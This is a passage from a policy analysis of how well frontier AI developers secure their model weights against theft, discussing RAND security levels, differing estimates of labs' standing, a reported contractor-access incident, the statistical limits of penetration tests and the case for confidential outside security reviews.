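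Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined how the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks improving would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. This list is more informative about the companies' weak points than the level is, because a journalist or legislator could ask about each item.

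Earlier estimates came with less support. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4 and said some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows many of the companies' security staff, but she presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody states the levels publicly. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated flatly that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, called the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

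These estimates may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a company has 35 of the roughly 40 measures on the SL3 list and would probably defeat a criminal gang. Someone who treats SL3 as a list would say the company doesn't meet it, and someone who treats it as a goal could say the company broadly does. Unless the estimators say which meaning they are using, a later and higher estimate isn't evidence that security has improved.

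Thiergart said in her talk that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's SL2 list rules out the practice, so a company that allowed it could have been "finishing SL2" only in a loose sense, however good the rest of its security was.

An estimate can also become outdated even if the company's defences don't change. RAND defines its attackers by their people, time and money, and AI increases what a given budget can achieve. In 2024, RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for finding and exploiting zero-days. Thiergart noted that by May 2025 somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Models have become far better at this since. A company that could likely thwart an attacker with $10,000 in 2024 might no longer be able to do so with the same controls.

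Known break-ins also provide evidence, though they rarely show which level a developer meets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported incident at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Using a model doesn't require having its weights, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic's controls on copying the weights failed. But it suggests a weakness in how Anthropic supervised its suppliers, and RAND's SL3 list requires suppliers with sensitive access to have security comparable to the developer's own.

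### Why a penetration test says little about states

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. OpenAI lists such tests among its checks, and Google says it runs them. A successful break-in is strong evidence against a claimed security level. If a small team reaches the weights in two weeks, the developer would struggle to argue that it can withstand ten professionals for several months.

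A test in which the attackers fail is much weaker evidence. If attackers of a given tier have a chance *p* of stealing the weights in one operation, then *n* independent tests at that tier will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs enough failed tests to bring that probability below 5 percent. The costs below assume that each test uses the tier's whole budget.

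| Chance of theft to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost at OC3 ($1 million each) | Cost at OC4 ($10 million each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 5 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 20% or more | 14 | $14 million | $140 million |
| 5% or more | 59 | $59 million | $590 million |
| 1% or more | 299 | $299 million | about $3 billion |

A large developer could run the tests in the first two rows at OC3. At OC4, each test would occupy 100 skilled people for a year, so even five would take 500 person-years. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same between tests, but developers change their systems all the time.

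At OC4, the law and the client's limits restrict commercial testers more than money does. They can't threaten an engineer's family, intercept a country's communications or place an employee in the company and wait three years. They also start without the zero-days and footholds in suppliers that a state may have collected long before it chose its target. RAND's experts scored bribery at 4 out of 5 for OC4, and a test that leaves out bribery can't show whether the company would withstand it.

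Testers can partly avoid this problem by assuming that the state has already succeeded at the first step. The developer gives them a working login, or switches off one security layer as if a zero-day had defeated it, and they try to reach the weights from there. This can show whether the remaining layers hold, but not how likely a state is to get that far or whether the same operation would defeat two layers at once.

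A reader also needs to know what security testers found. OpenAI says in its framework that it uses red teams and penetration tests, but not who did the testing, what access the testers had or whether they reached the weights. This statement doesn't show whether the controls withstood the tests.

### What a confidential review could add

A developer could let an outside assessor see what it can't safely publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The access was for AI safety reviews, not a security audit, but it shows that a frontier developer can open its systems to outsiders.

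A security assessor with similar access could answer many of the questions that the public documents leave open. The assessor could count the people who can copy the weights, look up the actual limit on outgoing data, and read the caveats that Anthropic redacted and the results that OpenAI's testers reported. It could then publish its conclusions without the details. Readers would learn a great deal about insider risk from a statement such as "Fewer than 50 people can copy the weights, and none of them can do it alone", which would help a thief very little. Anthropic could also address its own complaint about RAND's assessments by giving RAND this access.

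For this to work, the assessor has to say what it compared the company with. An assessor that uses RAND's SL3 list can report which entries are in place, and a second assessor with the same access should reach nearly the same result. An assessor that reports only that the company "meets the SL3 goal" is giving a professional opinion about how an attack would turn out. That opinion would be better informed than Thiergart's or Rosen's, but readers would still have to take it on trust. The assessor could reduce the need for trust by stating which systems it examined and when, what it assumed about the attackers, and which parts of its judgement were most uncertain.

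An assessor may be reluctant to publish a harsh verdict because the developer can withdraw its access. Giving an outsider an employee's access also adds one more person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or impersonate. That risk is manageable if the assessor can inspect the controls and logs without being able to copy the weights, a restriction that RAND's lists would also impose on most employees.

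At SL4 and above, a private assessor could confirm that the hardware limits the flow of data and that the layers are separate, but would rarely know which tools states hold in reserve. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments. An assessor with the same information could judge how well the defences would withstand attacks that states can carry out, though the public would see even less of the assessor's reasoning.
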